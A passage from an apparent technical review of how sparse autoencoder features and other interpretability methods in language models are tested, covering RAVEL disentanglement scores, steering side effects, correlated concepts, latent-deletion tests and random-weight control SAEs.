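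| MDAS | 0.656 | 0.827 | 0.601 | 0.656 |

The country columns are for new cities, and the last two columns give disentanglement scores. Leaving the model unchanged scores 0.5. Even the best method does only moderately better than that, and PCA and the SAE do worse. The SAE may have done poorly partly because the classifier chose latents that are good for reading an attribute, regardless of their effect. For language, the chosen latents had an isolation score of 0.92 and a cause score of 0.05, so swapping them changed almost nothing.

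DAS has the opposite problem. Changing its country subspace usually made the model place the city in the new country, but it also changed about 70% of the answers about other attributes. Training DAS both to change the country and to preserve the other attributes raised the isolation score to 0.83 and lowered the cause score to 0.66.

The cause and isolation scores must be reported separately, as the results for verbs show. "Past tense" here means a particular form, such as "walked", so passing the test would require a verb whose past tense is "ate" and whose singular is still "walks". No such verb exists. On new verbs, DAS scored 0.92 on cause for past tense and 0.12 on isolation, which amounts to swapping the whole verb. MDAS scored 0.01 and 0.88, which amounts to doing nothing. The averages, 0.52 for DAS and 0.45 for MDAS, hide the fact that the two methods failed in opposite ways.

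Larger subspaces generally raise the cause score and lower the isolation score. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions for DAS and MDAS, and one of the two largest sizes worked best for most attributes. At 2,048 dimensions, the feature takes up half of the activation's dimensions. The scores also depend on the layer. The isolation score of MDAS for country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

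### A mask over latents

Karvonen and colleagues adapted RAVEL for *SAEBench* by replacing the classifier with a learned mask. Each latent gets a number between 0 and 1, and these form a vector $m$. The latents for the two cities then combine as

$$z_{\text{new}} = (1 - m) \odot z_{\text{Paris}} + m \odot z_{\text{Tokyo}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The decoder turns $z_{\text{new}}$ back into an activation, which replaces the one at the last token of "Paris". Training pushes the entries of $m$ towards 0 or 1, so that in the end each latent comes from one city or the other.

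The mask is trained on 7,000 examples, half for cause and half for isolation, and scored on 3,000 others. The test covers cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). Testing an SAE with 16,000 latents takes about 45 minutes on a consumer graphics card, after about 45 minutes of setup.

Poor reconstruction can lower the isolation score, as can latents that mix concepts. An SAE never rebuilds an activation exactly, so interventions often add the reconstruction error back to ensure that only the chosen latents change. Karvonen and colleagues left the error out because they found that adding it back often lowered disentanglement by about 0.02. As a result, even a mask of all zeros replaces the original activation with its reconstruction, which can cause wrong answers about other attributes. Running the test once with this mask would show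 how much poor reconstruction and mixed latents each contribute to these errors.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained a supervised combination of MDAS and MDBM, which scored 0.87. If this figure is for the same model, the Gemma Scope SAE's score is about 56% of the way from 0.5 to 0.87.

However, the score is for a whole set of latents, which can be very large. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran this selection for the country a city is in. They used three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents. The mask selected 2,828 latents in a top-k SAE, 3,654 in a Matryoshka SAE and 12,900 in a standard ReLU SAE. Some of this spread across latents is expected, because the dataset has 158 countries and each may need its own latent. But a good score for thousands of latents does not show that any one of them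 should be labelled "country". Researchers should report the size of the mask with the score, preferably alongside the scores for much smaller masks.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that scores on this test tended to be higher for SAEs with more than 400 active latents per token, well above the usual range of 20 to 200. Comparisons of SAE designs should therefore use SAEs of similar sparsity.

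### Variables other than facts

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, extends this kind of test to multiple-choice questions, addition and other tasks. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables that the model might follow, then changes a variable in the algorithm and makes the matching swap in the model. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two outputs agree.

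When a model adds two numbers, for example, one variable could be whether a 1 is carried. The sum 17 + 25 has a carry and 30 + 47 does not. Taking the carry from the second sum and everything else from the first gives 32 instead of 42. If a feature holds the carry, replacing its value on the first sum with its value on the second should make the model answer 32.

The table gives some results for Gemma-2-2B, in percent. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is for the best layer. The first task uses school science questions, and the variable is the position of the right answer in the list.

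| Method | Answer position | Continent | Country | Language | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 31 (35) |
| Mask over plain entries | 63 (80) | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 33 (43) |
| Mask over PCA | 64 (81) | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 32 (44) |
| Mask over SAE latents | 54 (70) | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 32 (44) |
| Whole activation | 43 (74) | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 29 (35) |

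DAS had the best average over layers on every task and model except the carried 1 in Gemma, where Mueller and colleagues judged that all methods performed at chance. SAE latents did no better than the plain entries of the activation. For the city attributes, half of the prompts are about the swapped attribute and half are about another, so changing nothing again scores 50%. At its best layer, the SAE mask scored 56% for country, compared with 57% for swapping the whole activation.

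DAS has an advantage here because it learns its subspace for the variable being tested, whereas the SAEs came from public collections and were trained without labels. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as an upper reference point for unsupervised methods. The ranking dates from 2025, and the benchmark has a public leaderboard for new methods.

The SAE results look worse than Chanin's 0.706, although both tests used Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The tests differ in their attributes, prompts and mask training, and the SAEs may also differ in width. A disentanglement score is therefore hard to interpret without the trivial baselines from the same test.

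For syntax, the counterpart to RAVEL is *CausalGym*, a 2024 benchmark by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts that compares causal interpretability methods on linguistic tasks. Grammar has a practical advantage, because a single word can reveal two concepts at once. Take "Yesterday, the man near the door" as the base and "Today, the men near the door" as the source, and swap only the number feature. The next verb then has four likely values:

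- **were:** the number changed and the tense stayed, as intended
- **was:** nothing changed
- **are:** both changed
- **is:** only the tense changed

The share of "were" outputs measures both whether the intervention changes number (cause) and whether it leaves tense alone (isolation). Doing nothing produces "was" and a complete swap produces "are", so both score 0 instead of 0.5. The source has to differ from the base in tense as well as number, because otherwise an intervention that also copied the tense would still produce "were".

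### Activations that no text produces

After the swap, the activation at "Paris" combines Japan as the country with French as the language. Probably no text would produce this activation, so the model's answer may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

Interchange interventions partly avoid this problem. They set the feature to a value it had on another text, whereas a constant such as the 10 in *LinguaLens* may be far outside the feature's usual range. Huang and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues both give this as a reason to prefer such swaps. Each part of the resulting activation is realistic, but the parts may not belong together.

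The objection is weaker for separable concepts, because their combinations occur in real text. For example, "Yesterday, the men near the door" combines the number of the source with the tense of the base. A researcher can run this text through the model and compare its activation with the patched one. If the two differ no more than the activations of similar sentences usually do, the swap probably hasn't produced an unusual activation.

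A useful check for facts is to swap the country feature between two cities in the same country, such as Lyon and Paris. This still mixes two activations, but the correct answers stay the same. If the model stops answering "France" or "French", the swap itself is disrupting the model, and failures in swaps with Tokyo may have the same cause.

### Subspaces that work without being used

A DAS subspace with 128 of 4,096 dimensions has 524,288 adjustable numbers. A search this flexible could find a subspace where interventions produce the right answers, even though the model doesn't normally use that subspace to reach them.

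For example, suppose the first entry of an activation differs between cities, but later layers don't use it. Changing the second entry can affect the answer, but it is 0 for every city, so the model must normally get the country from somewhere else. Let Paris be $(1, 0)$ and Tokyo $(5, 0)$. Swapping either entry alone has no effect on the answer. But a search can combine them into the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Replacing Paris's component along this direction with Tokyo's turns Paris into $(3, 2)$, and the 2 in the second entry may be enough to produce "Japan".

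Comparing the patched activation with activations from ordinary runs would reveal this problem, because the second entry is never 2 in those runs. The check that exposed latent 4:mlp:961 in Pythia-70M would miss it, because the combined direction takes different values for Paris and Tokyo in ordinary runs.

Defenders of supervised search can point to tests on new entities and templates, which rule out plain memorisation, but in this example the false direction would also work on new cities. They can also argue that if DAS could always find something that works, it should have found the carried 1 in Gemma, where it did no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may not use such a variable or may not store it linearly. This result is reassuring, but it does not show that any particular success is genuine.

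The learned mask in *SAEBench* raises the same doubt, since it chooses among tens of thousands of latents. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and others, in which SAEs with frozen random encoders or decoders did about as well at causal editing as fully trained ones. If this result holds up, much of a good score can come from the selection, which makes the score weak evidence about what the SAE learned. A supervised search is best used to find candidates, which then need the comparison with real activations.

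### When the effect does not fit the description

Hoang and colleagues review several studies in which the texts that activate a latent did not predict its effects. In some studies, latents with clear descriptions had weak or unexpected effects. In others, steering worked on some prompts but backfired on others. Arad and colleagues (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output features, which have an effect on the output that people can understand. A latent that is active on texts about France could be an input feature and do little to make the model write about France.

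Hoang and colleagues measured how consistent a latent's effect is. They removed the same latent $j$ in many contexts $c$ and recorded the change in the scores of all possible next tokens,

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi(\text{reconstruction without } j) - \phi(\text{full reconstruction}),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the rest of the model. At the layer itself, removing a latent always subtracts the same direction, scaled by the latent's value. Later layers then process this change differently depending on the prompt. To summarise the result, they took the average cosine between the changes from different contexts, which is 1 if the effect always points the same way.

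Across the three SAEs, 10,632 of the latents that the mask had selected for country had enough data to analyse. Only 25 of these had one stable direction of effect. Another 14% to 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects that mostly stayed within a few dimensions.

They did the same for latents that were active on nearly all examples of tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. In a task where the model learns labels for groups of words, removing nine of these latents from the top-k SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other latents that were similarly active left it at 93.6% on average. But only three of the 239 latents selected across these tasks and SAEs had a single direction of effect.

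A latent can have the right name even if the direction of its effect varies between prompts. A good plural latent should raise the score of "are" relative to "is" in one sentence and "have" relative to "has" in another, and these are different changes in the token scores. A latent that helps to copy words should raise the score of whichever word the prompt contains. The result is stronger evidence against expecting one fixed steering vector to have the same effect everywhere than against the latents' names. It comes from one layer of one model, with at most 64 contexts per latent, and Hoang and colleagues did not choose the latents by their descriptions. Anyone testing a named latent should look at its effect on individual prompts as well as the average.

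A latent can also point in the right direction but never become active when its concept is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested for this in a toy model that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with it. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of 22 recovered features were causally inert, meaning that the matching latent was never active when the feature was present, so removing that latent had no effect. In a well-trained SAE, two of 22 were inert.

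Part of the explanation is that the toy model sometimes stores two features as exact opposites, $v$ and $-v$. A latent with direction $v$ matches both if we ignore the sign, but its ReLU makes it active for only one. Pushing the activation along $v$ can still change the other feature, so the latent may successfully steer that feature even though it is useless for detecting it.

This is a small study by one independent researcher, mostly on artificial data. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, Bal tested 83 concepts, recovered seven and found one of those seven inert. With so few cases, the true rate of inert latents among recovered concepts could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 60%. But Bal's result suggests two easy precautions. Researchers can confirm that a latent is active on texts that contain the concept before removing or swapping it, and they can keep the sign when comparing directions.

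## Separating concepts that usually occur together

Country and language were hard to separate in RAVEL, probably in part because a city's country largely predicts its language. Many properties of ordinary text are correlated like this. When two concepts nearly always appear together, a method can use a single feature for both and still reconstruct the activations well and pass a test for either concept.

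### Four kinds of sentence

Suppose 1,000 sentences vary in topic and sentiment like this:

| | Positive | Not positive |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 475 | 25 |
| Other topics | 25 | 475 |

The two concepts, being about science and being positive, have a correlation of 0.9. A feature that is on whenever a sentence is about science, positive or both matches each concept in 97.5% of the sentences, so testing it against one concept at a time would reveal almost no errors.

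Training an SAE on these sentences also favours merging the concepts. Suppose the model represents the two concepts with perpendicular directions of equal strength. A single latent halfway between them can then reproduce $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variance that the concepts cause, where $\rho$ is their correlation. When $\rho$ is 0.9, that is 95%. A second latent would recover the other 5% but add to the sparsity penalty.

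The next table shows how four different features respond to each kind of sentence.

| The feature detects | Science, positive | Science, not positive | Other, positive | Other, not positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | on | on | off | off |
| Positive sentiment | on | off | on | off |
| Either one | on | on | on | off |
| Both together | on | off | off | off |

All four features agree on the first and last columns, which hold 95% of the sentences. Telling the features apart requires both of the rare kinds of sentence. If the only rare sentences in the test are "science, not positive", for example, a science feature looks the same as one that detects either concept. The test also needs the common kinds, because without them a feature for "science but not positive" would pass as a science feature.

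A test therefore needs sentences from all four cells, preferably in equal numbers. In a balanced test, the feature that activates when either concept is present matches each concept only 75% of the time. A random sample of 100 sentences from the first table would contain about five from the rare cells, which is too few.

### Training on differences between texts

An SAE can also learn from pairs of texts. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, introduced the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), whose input is the difference between two activations. In their example, one text reads "pretty pink round matte frame" and the other "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each text involves five concepts, but only three of them differ. For texts $x$ and $\tilde x$ with activations $f(x)$ and $f(\tilde x)$, the SSAE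 computes

$$\delta = f(\tilde x) - f(x), \qquad \hat c = W_e(\delta - b_d) + b_e, \qquad \hat\delta = W_d\,\hat c + b_d.$$

Each entry of $\hat c$ should be the change in one concept. There is no ReLU because changes can be positive or negative. Training minimises $\lVert \delta - \hat\delta \rVert_2^2$ while keeping the average number of non-zero entries in $\hat c$ below a limit $\beta$. In practice, the limit applies to the sum of the entries' absolute values, which is easier to optimise. Training does not require labels for what changed in each pair.

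If the model represents concepts linearly, any concept with the same value in both texts cancels out of $\delta$. The SSAE only has to account for the concepts that changed, whereas an ordinary SAE has to account for everything in the text.

Joshi and colleagues prove that an SSAE can identify the changing concepts, up to order and scale, under several conditions. The most important is that no two concepts always change together. Concepts may be correlated, and nearly all of them may change in every pair, as long as some pairs change topic without sentiment and others change sentiment without topic. When sentences from the first table are paired at random, both concepts change in about 45% of pairs and only one changes in 9.5%. These pairs meet the condition, although most of them don't help separate topic from sentiment.

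The other conditions are harder to meet. The limit $\beta$ has to equal the true average number of changes, which nobody knows for ordinary text. The size of each change also has to vary continuously, but tense can only flip between present and past. Joshi and colleagues mention that a weaker condition would be enough, but the theorem as stated does not cover two-valued concepts.

### An experiment with controlled correlations

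Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how several methods cope as two concepts become more correlated. They used grammar rules to generate 382,884 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with a known value for four concepts:

- **Voice:** active or passive
- **Tense:** present or past
- **Sentiment:** positive, neutral or negative
- **Domain:** news, science, fantasy or other

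The sentence "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. Rules that generate sentences like this make it easy to produce rare combinations of these attributes. In one negative sentence about science, a discredited theory rejects inconclusive evidence.

In the experiment's causal model, the four concepts determine the sentence, the language model turns the sentence into activations, and the method under test turns the activations into features. A hidden common cause makes two values, such as science and positive, more likely to appear together. Mueller and colleagues created this correlation by selecting training sentences to reach a chosen level between 0 and 1. They kept the language model's weights fixed and the concepts uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a falling score cannot come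 from a change in the model or a harder test.

They ran the experiment on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with these methods:

- **Standard SAEs** of three designs: ReLU, top-k and SpADE, which makes weaker assumptions about the geometry of concepts
- **SSAEs**, which learned from each training sentence paired with a random other one
- **Public SAEs** from ordinary text
- **Linear probes** with access to the labels, as an upper reference
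- **Two baselines**: an SAE with random weights, and the single entries of the activation (neurons) that best match each concept

Their main score is a version of the MCC. The four concepts have eleven values in total. For each value, they picked the feature with the highest correlation on the training sentences, then measured its correlation with that value on the test sentences. They averaged these correlations within each concept, then averaged the four results. The matching doesn't have to be one-to-one, so one feature may be the best match for several values.

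Probes did best by a wide margin, and SSAEs did best among the methods without labels. Scores for probes and SpADE stayed fairly constant up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell. Scores for SSAEs did not drop much until the correlation reached 1, as their theory predicts. In principle, a couple of examples in which the concepts differ are enough to separate them, but most methods, including supervised ones, got worse well before such examples ran out.

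When Mueller and colleagues correlated past tense with passive voice instead, the ranking was much the same, with probes dropping sharply once the correlation reached 0.9. The public SAEs recovered past tense far better than the SAEs trained on the generated sentences, especially on Gemma. A large and varied training set may therefore help as much as carefully selecting sentences.

The search for the best feature may cause some of the decline. If the search used the same correlated sentences as the training, as the definition of the score suggests, it could pick the wrong feature even when the SAE had learned the right one. At a correlation of 1, the labels for science and positive are identical, so the search has to return the same feature for both. Choosing the features on a small balanced set would show how much of the decline comes from the SAE.

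To find out why the SAEs scored so far below the ideal of 1, Mueller and colleagues also computed the disentanglement score DCI-D and its counterpart, completeness, which is high if each concept depends on only one feature. Let $P_{ij}$ be feature $i$'s share of the total importance of all features for predicting concept $j$. With $n$ features, completeness is

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_i P_{ij} \log_n P_{ij}.$$

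A concept spread evenly over 10 of 1,000 features would get a completeness score of $1 - \log 10/\log 1000 \approx 0.67$. All the SAEs had high disentanglement and low completeness, and simple probes on all the features together recovered the concepts almost perfectly. Most probes improved little beyond about ten features, but those on ReLU SAEs were still improving at 50.

These results suggest that each feature belongs to one concept, although each concept has many features. If so, steering a feature should change its concept, though perhaps not very reliably, without changing the others.

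### Steering one concept changes others

To test this, Mueller and colleagues set one feature at a time to five times its highest training value and recorded the effect on every concept. They measured the effect with probes on the model's final layer. The result is a matrix with a row for each intervention and a column for each concept. Here is an invented example, with changes in log-probability:

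| Feature steered | Science | Positive | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Positive | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Past tense | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

Let $E_{ij}$ be the absolute change in concept $j$ after steering the feature for concept $i$. The two scores are

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{E_{ii}}{\sum_{j \neq i} E_{ij}}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{E_{ii}}{\sum_{j \neq i} E_{ji}}.$$

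Selectivity divides the intended effect by the sum of the other effects in its row, and independence divides it by the sum of the other effects in its column. The science feature has a selectivity of 2.0/(0.8 + 0.2) = 2.0, and the concept of science has an independence of 2.0/(0.5 + 0.1) = 3.3. The sums leave out other values of the same concept, because making a text more scientific should make it less like fantasy.

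These are the published averages, for training data with a weak and a strong correlation between science and positive:

| SAE | Correlation | Pythia, independence | Pythia, selectivity | Gemma, independence | Gemma, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Top-k | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Top-k | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
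| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

With a selectivity of 0.30, the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine other values, so each is on average a bit under half as large as the intended effect. An intervention that moved every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, so the features do favour their own concepts, but not by much. The best feature of each SAE had a selectivity between 0.61 and 2.74, where a score of 1 means that the side effects together equal the intended effect. Longer lists of concepts lower both scores, so they are comparable only between tests that use the same list.

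Stronger correlation in the training data did not consistently worsen the side effects. Steering was already far from selective at a correlation of 0.1, so balancing an SAE's training data is not enough to produce features that can be changed separately. The language model may have learned to associate the concepts from ordinary text, but the experiment cannot test this explanation because the language model never changes.

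Some of the side effects may come from the size of the intervention, since five times the highest training value is far outside a feature's normal range. On ordinary sentences, each probe was accurate for its own concept and at chance for the others, which rules out the simplest kind of measurement error, but it is less clear how the probes behave on activations pushed this far.

Mueller and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the feature to steer. One picks the feature that best matches the label, and the other picks the one with the largest estimated effect on a final-layer probe. The second method produced larger effects that were slightly less selective overall, but the general pattern was the same.

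Given the prompt "Once upon a time," Gemma wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder when steered with a science feature learned from uncorrelated data. When the feature was learned from data with a correlation of 1, the girl had a heart condition and was also "brave". Steering Pythia with the positive feature learned from fully correlated data produced a sentence about "high-fidelity material in the air-conditioning system". These are single examples, but they show what a merged feature might do.

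### Additive effects are not independent effects

Two features are disjoint, in the terminology of Mueller and colleagues, if the effect of steering both equals the sum of their separate effects:

$$\Delta_{\text{both}} = \Delta_A + \Delta_B.$$

Two features are independent if steering one does not affect the other's concept. In the invented matrix, steering the science and positive features together should raise "positive" by 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3 if the features are disjoint. But the features are not independent, because steering the science feature alone raises "positive" by 0.8.

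In the experiment, the sums of the individual effects predicted the joint effects with an $R^2$ of 1.00 for every SAE on Pythia and at least 0.93 on Gemma, even at a correlation of 0.9. So the features were nearly disjoint, even though side effects were widespread.

Additivity does not establish that the features act on separate subspaces, although Mueller and colleagues interpret it that way. For a linear probe with weights $w$, adding vectors $a$ and $b$ to an activation changes the output by $w \cdot a + w \cdot b$ whatever their directions, so even two copies of the same feature would pass the test. Additivity is almost automatic for the SSAEs, because Mueller and colleagues trained them on the final layer, the same layer the probes read. It is more informative for the other SAEs, which are at a middle layer, because the later layers could have made the effects interact.

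Disjoint features are still useful because their side effects are predictable. If effects also scale with steering strength, steering a second feature in the opposite direction can cancel a side effect. In the example, adding the science feature at full strength and subtracting 0.53 of the positive feature changes "positive" by 0.8 − 0.53 × 1.5, or about zero, and still raises "science" by about 1.7. This requires a measured matrix of effects for all the concepts that matter, and being able to control a combination of features is not evidence that either one matches its name.

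### Deleting latents to repair a biased probe

Karvonen and colleagues built two tests for *SAEBench* that delete latents instead of steering them. Steering a few important latents can change an output even if many others carry the same concept. Deleting latents removes the concept completely only if the researcher has found every latent that carries it, so deletion is a better test of whether a small group captures the concept.

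Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned the wrong thing. One version uses short biographies labelled with profession and gender:

1. Make a biased set with only male professors and female nurses, and a balanced set with all four combinations.
2. Train a linear probe on the biased set. Profession and gender have identical labels there, so the probe can learn either or both.
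3. Train another probe to predict gender, and rank the latents by how much they contribute to its output.
4. Set the top latents, typically 20, to zero.
5. Measure how well the biased probe now predicts profession on the balanced set.

The gender probe in step 3 needs examples in which gender and profession differ, because otherwise it could learn profession too. The score is

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{deleted}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

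where $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the accuracy before the deletion, $A_{\text{deleted}}$ the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If deletion raises the accuracy from 62% to 80% and the oracle reaches 95%, the score is 18/33, or 0.55.

A low score has at least two possible explanations. The SAE may have spread gender over more latents than the test deletes, or the deleted latents may also carry information about profession. If the score keeps rising when the test is repeated with more latents deleted, gender was probably spread out. Karvonen and colleagues tried deleting 5 to 500 latents and found that the ranking of SAE designs was stable up to about 50.

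Karvonen and colleagues also used three other pairs of professions, such as surgeon and psychologist, and four pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, with sentiment as the unwanted concept. Matryoshka SAEs did best on Gemma-2-2B but had no advantage on Pythia-160M. They suggest that the smaller model represents such concepts less robustly. For most SAE designs, larger SAEs did worse, which they attribute to feature splitting.

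### Deleting latents to harm only one probe

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) works with more than two classes and does not need a biased dataset. For example, the biographies can come from accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. For each profession, the researcher trains a probe to distinguish that profession from the other four and finds the latents that contribute most to the probe. They then delete the latents for one profession at a time and test all five probes. Deleting the dentist latents should reduce the accuracy of only the dentist probe.

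Let $A_j$ be the normal accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy without the latents for class $i$. The score is the average loss for the targeted probes minus the average loss for the others:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

If the targeted probes lose 25 percentage points on average and the others lose two, the score is 0.23. The published formula has the opposite sign, which would give good separation a negative score, but Karvonen and colleagues describe high scores as good.

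TPP is a weaker test than SCR for correlated concepts because each text belongs to exactly one class. The five professions are values of a single concept, so nobody can fill all four cells for "dentist" and "attorney". A good score shows that different professions have different latents, but not that "dentist" is separate from something that usually accompanies it, such as medical vocabulary.

Both tests are fast because they need only stored activations. After setup, SCR takes about six minutes and TPP about two for an SAE with 16,000 latents. But the language model never runs with the latents deleted, so the tests measure what a probe can detect from the remaining latents, not what the model uses. A later audit also found both tests unreliable.

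### Building a test for correlated concepts

The first step is to count how often each combination of two concepts occurs (both, only the first, only the second, or neither), both in the texts used to find the feature and in the test texts. The next step is to include about the same number of test texts for each combination, leaving out pairs of concepts that cannot be varied independently.

The number of cells grows quickly. The four concepts in the experiment by Mueller and colleagues have 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 48 combinations, or about 21 test sentences each. With less text, it is possible to cover every pair of concepts without covering every combination. For three two-valued concepts, four kinds of sentence are enough:

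| Tense | Voice | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Active | Other |
| Present | Passive | Science |
| Past | Active | Science |
| Past | Passive | Other |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. This design removes the correlations between pairs of concepts, but it cannot detect every feature that responds to a combination of all three.

Researchers should report the feature's average value in each cell as well as an overall score. If a science feature averages 4 on positive science sentences and 1 on negative ones, it partly depends on sentiment, even if its average is higher on science than on any other topic.

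For interventions, a full matrix of the effect of steering each feature on each concept is more useful than a summary such as selectivity, because it shows which concepts interfere and in which direction. The columns should include untargeted concepts that might also change, such as text length and formality. Steering at several strengths, including values within the feature's normal range, would show whether the side effects appear only at extreme strengths.

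Researchers can also steer two features at once toward a rare combination, such as a negative sentence about science. A feature that merges the two concepts can do well on a common combination, because it changes both in the desired direction. Producing a negative sentence about science requires changing one concept without the other.

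## Controls, baselines and noise

To interpret a score of 0.72 on a test like RAVEL, we need to know what an SAE with random parts would score, how much the score varies between runs of the test, and whether a simpler method does better.

### SAEs with random parts

Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on a language model whose weights were random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised part of the SAE instead. They used three kinds of control:

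- **Frozen decoder:** Each latent keeps a random direction, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The directions can move, but each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** The encoder's weights stay random, so chance largely decides which texts activate each latent. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

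They trained these controls and ordinary SAEs on the same 500 million tokens. The table shows their results for batch-top-k SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE has 73,728 latents, of which about 160 are active per token. The ranges are standard deviations over three seeds. Editing is the RAVEL disentanglement score.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
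|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.731 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

No single control in Korznikov and colleagues' study matched the trained SAE on both probing and editing. Their summary says the controls match trained SAEs on automated descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), but the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen SAE. Leaving the model unchanged would score about 0.5 on editing, so the trained SAE gained 0.22, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder only 0.05. At this layer, only the soft-frozen SAE edited about as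 well as the trained one, a weaker result than Hoang and colleagues' summary of the study implies.

The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of up to $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a concept's direction, while two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random starting point will practically never be close enough for a latent to reach a cosine of 1 with a given concept, but 0.6 may be enough for an edit. In their tests, the SAEs edited better when their directions had more freedom to learn. The editing score was 0.73 with a minimum cosine of 0.8 to the starting point, 0.68 with a minimum of 0.95, and 0.56 with completely frozen directions of the same kind.

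At layer 19 and in a Llama model, all the controls scored within about 0.05 of the trained SAEs on editing. However, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, so the scores were close mostly because none of the SAEs did well.

Across all layers and designs, trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three seeds per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. The study still shows that a good benchmark score is not enough to validate an SAE's latents, since an SAE with random directions came within 0.03 of a trained one on probing. Korznikov and colleagues present this result as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs in general.

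### Removing all the learning

Chanin's audit of *SAEBench* includes a harsher control, an SAE with a random encoder and decoder. Chanin set its threshold so that about as many latents were active as in the trained SAE. Another control keeps the trained encoder but shuffles the decoder, so that each latent gets another latent's direction.

| Test | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
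| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), top 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), top 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The fully random SAE did worse on all these tests and on a larger probing test. This partly answers Korznikov and colleagues, because it suggests that their controls did well because of the parts they still trained. But the random SAE's probing score of 0.744 would look respectable next to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

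Probing and automated descriptions don't use the decoder, so shuffling it didn't change their results. These two tests are therefore evidence only of association. On RAVEL, both controls scored well below 0.5, probably because the model has to run on the SAE's reconstruction, which is nonsense for these controls. An SAE can therefore beat them easily on RAVEL, so 0.5 is a better baseline.

Chanin's two controls need no training, so there is little reason to leave them out. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each frozen SAE on one data-centre graphics card. Frozen SAEs are worth that time when someone claims that a new design learns better features.

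### Five runs of the same test

To measure noise in the tests themselves, Chanin ran each one five times on the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. The seed affects choices such as which latents a test samples. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two SAEs tested once each has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Since five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, Chanin uses the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom to get the smallest reliable difference at the 95% level:

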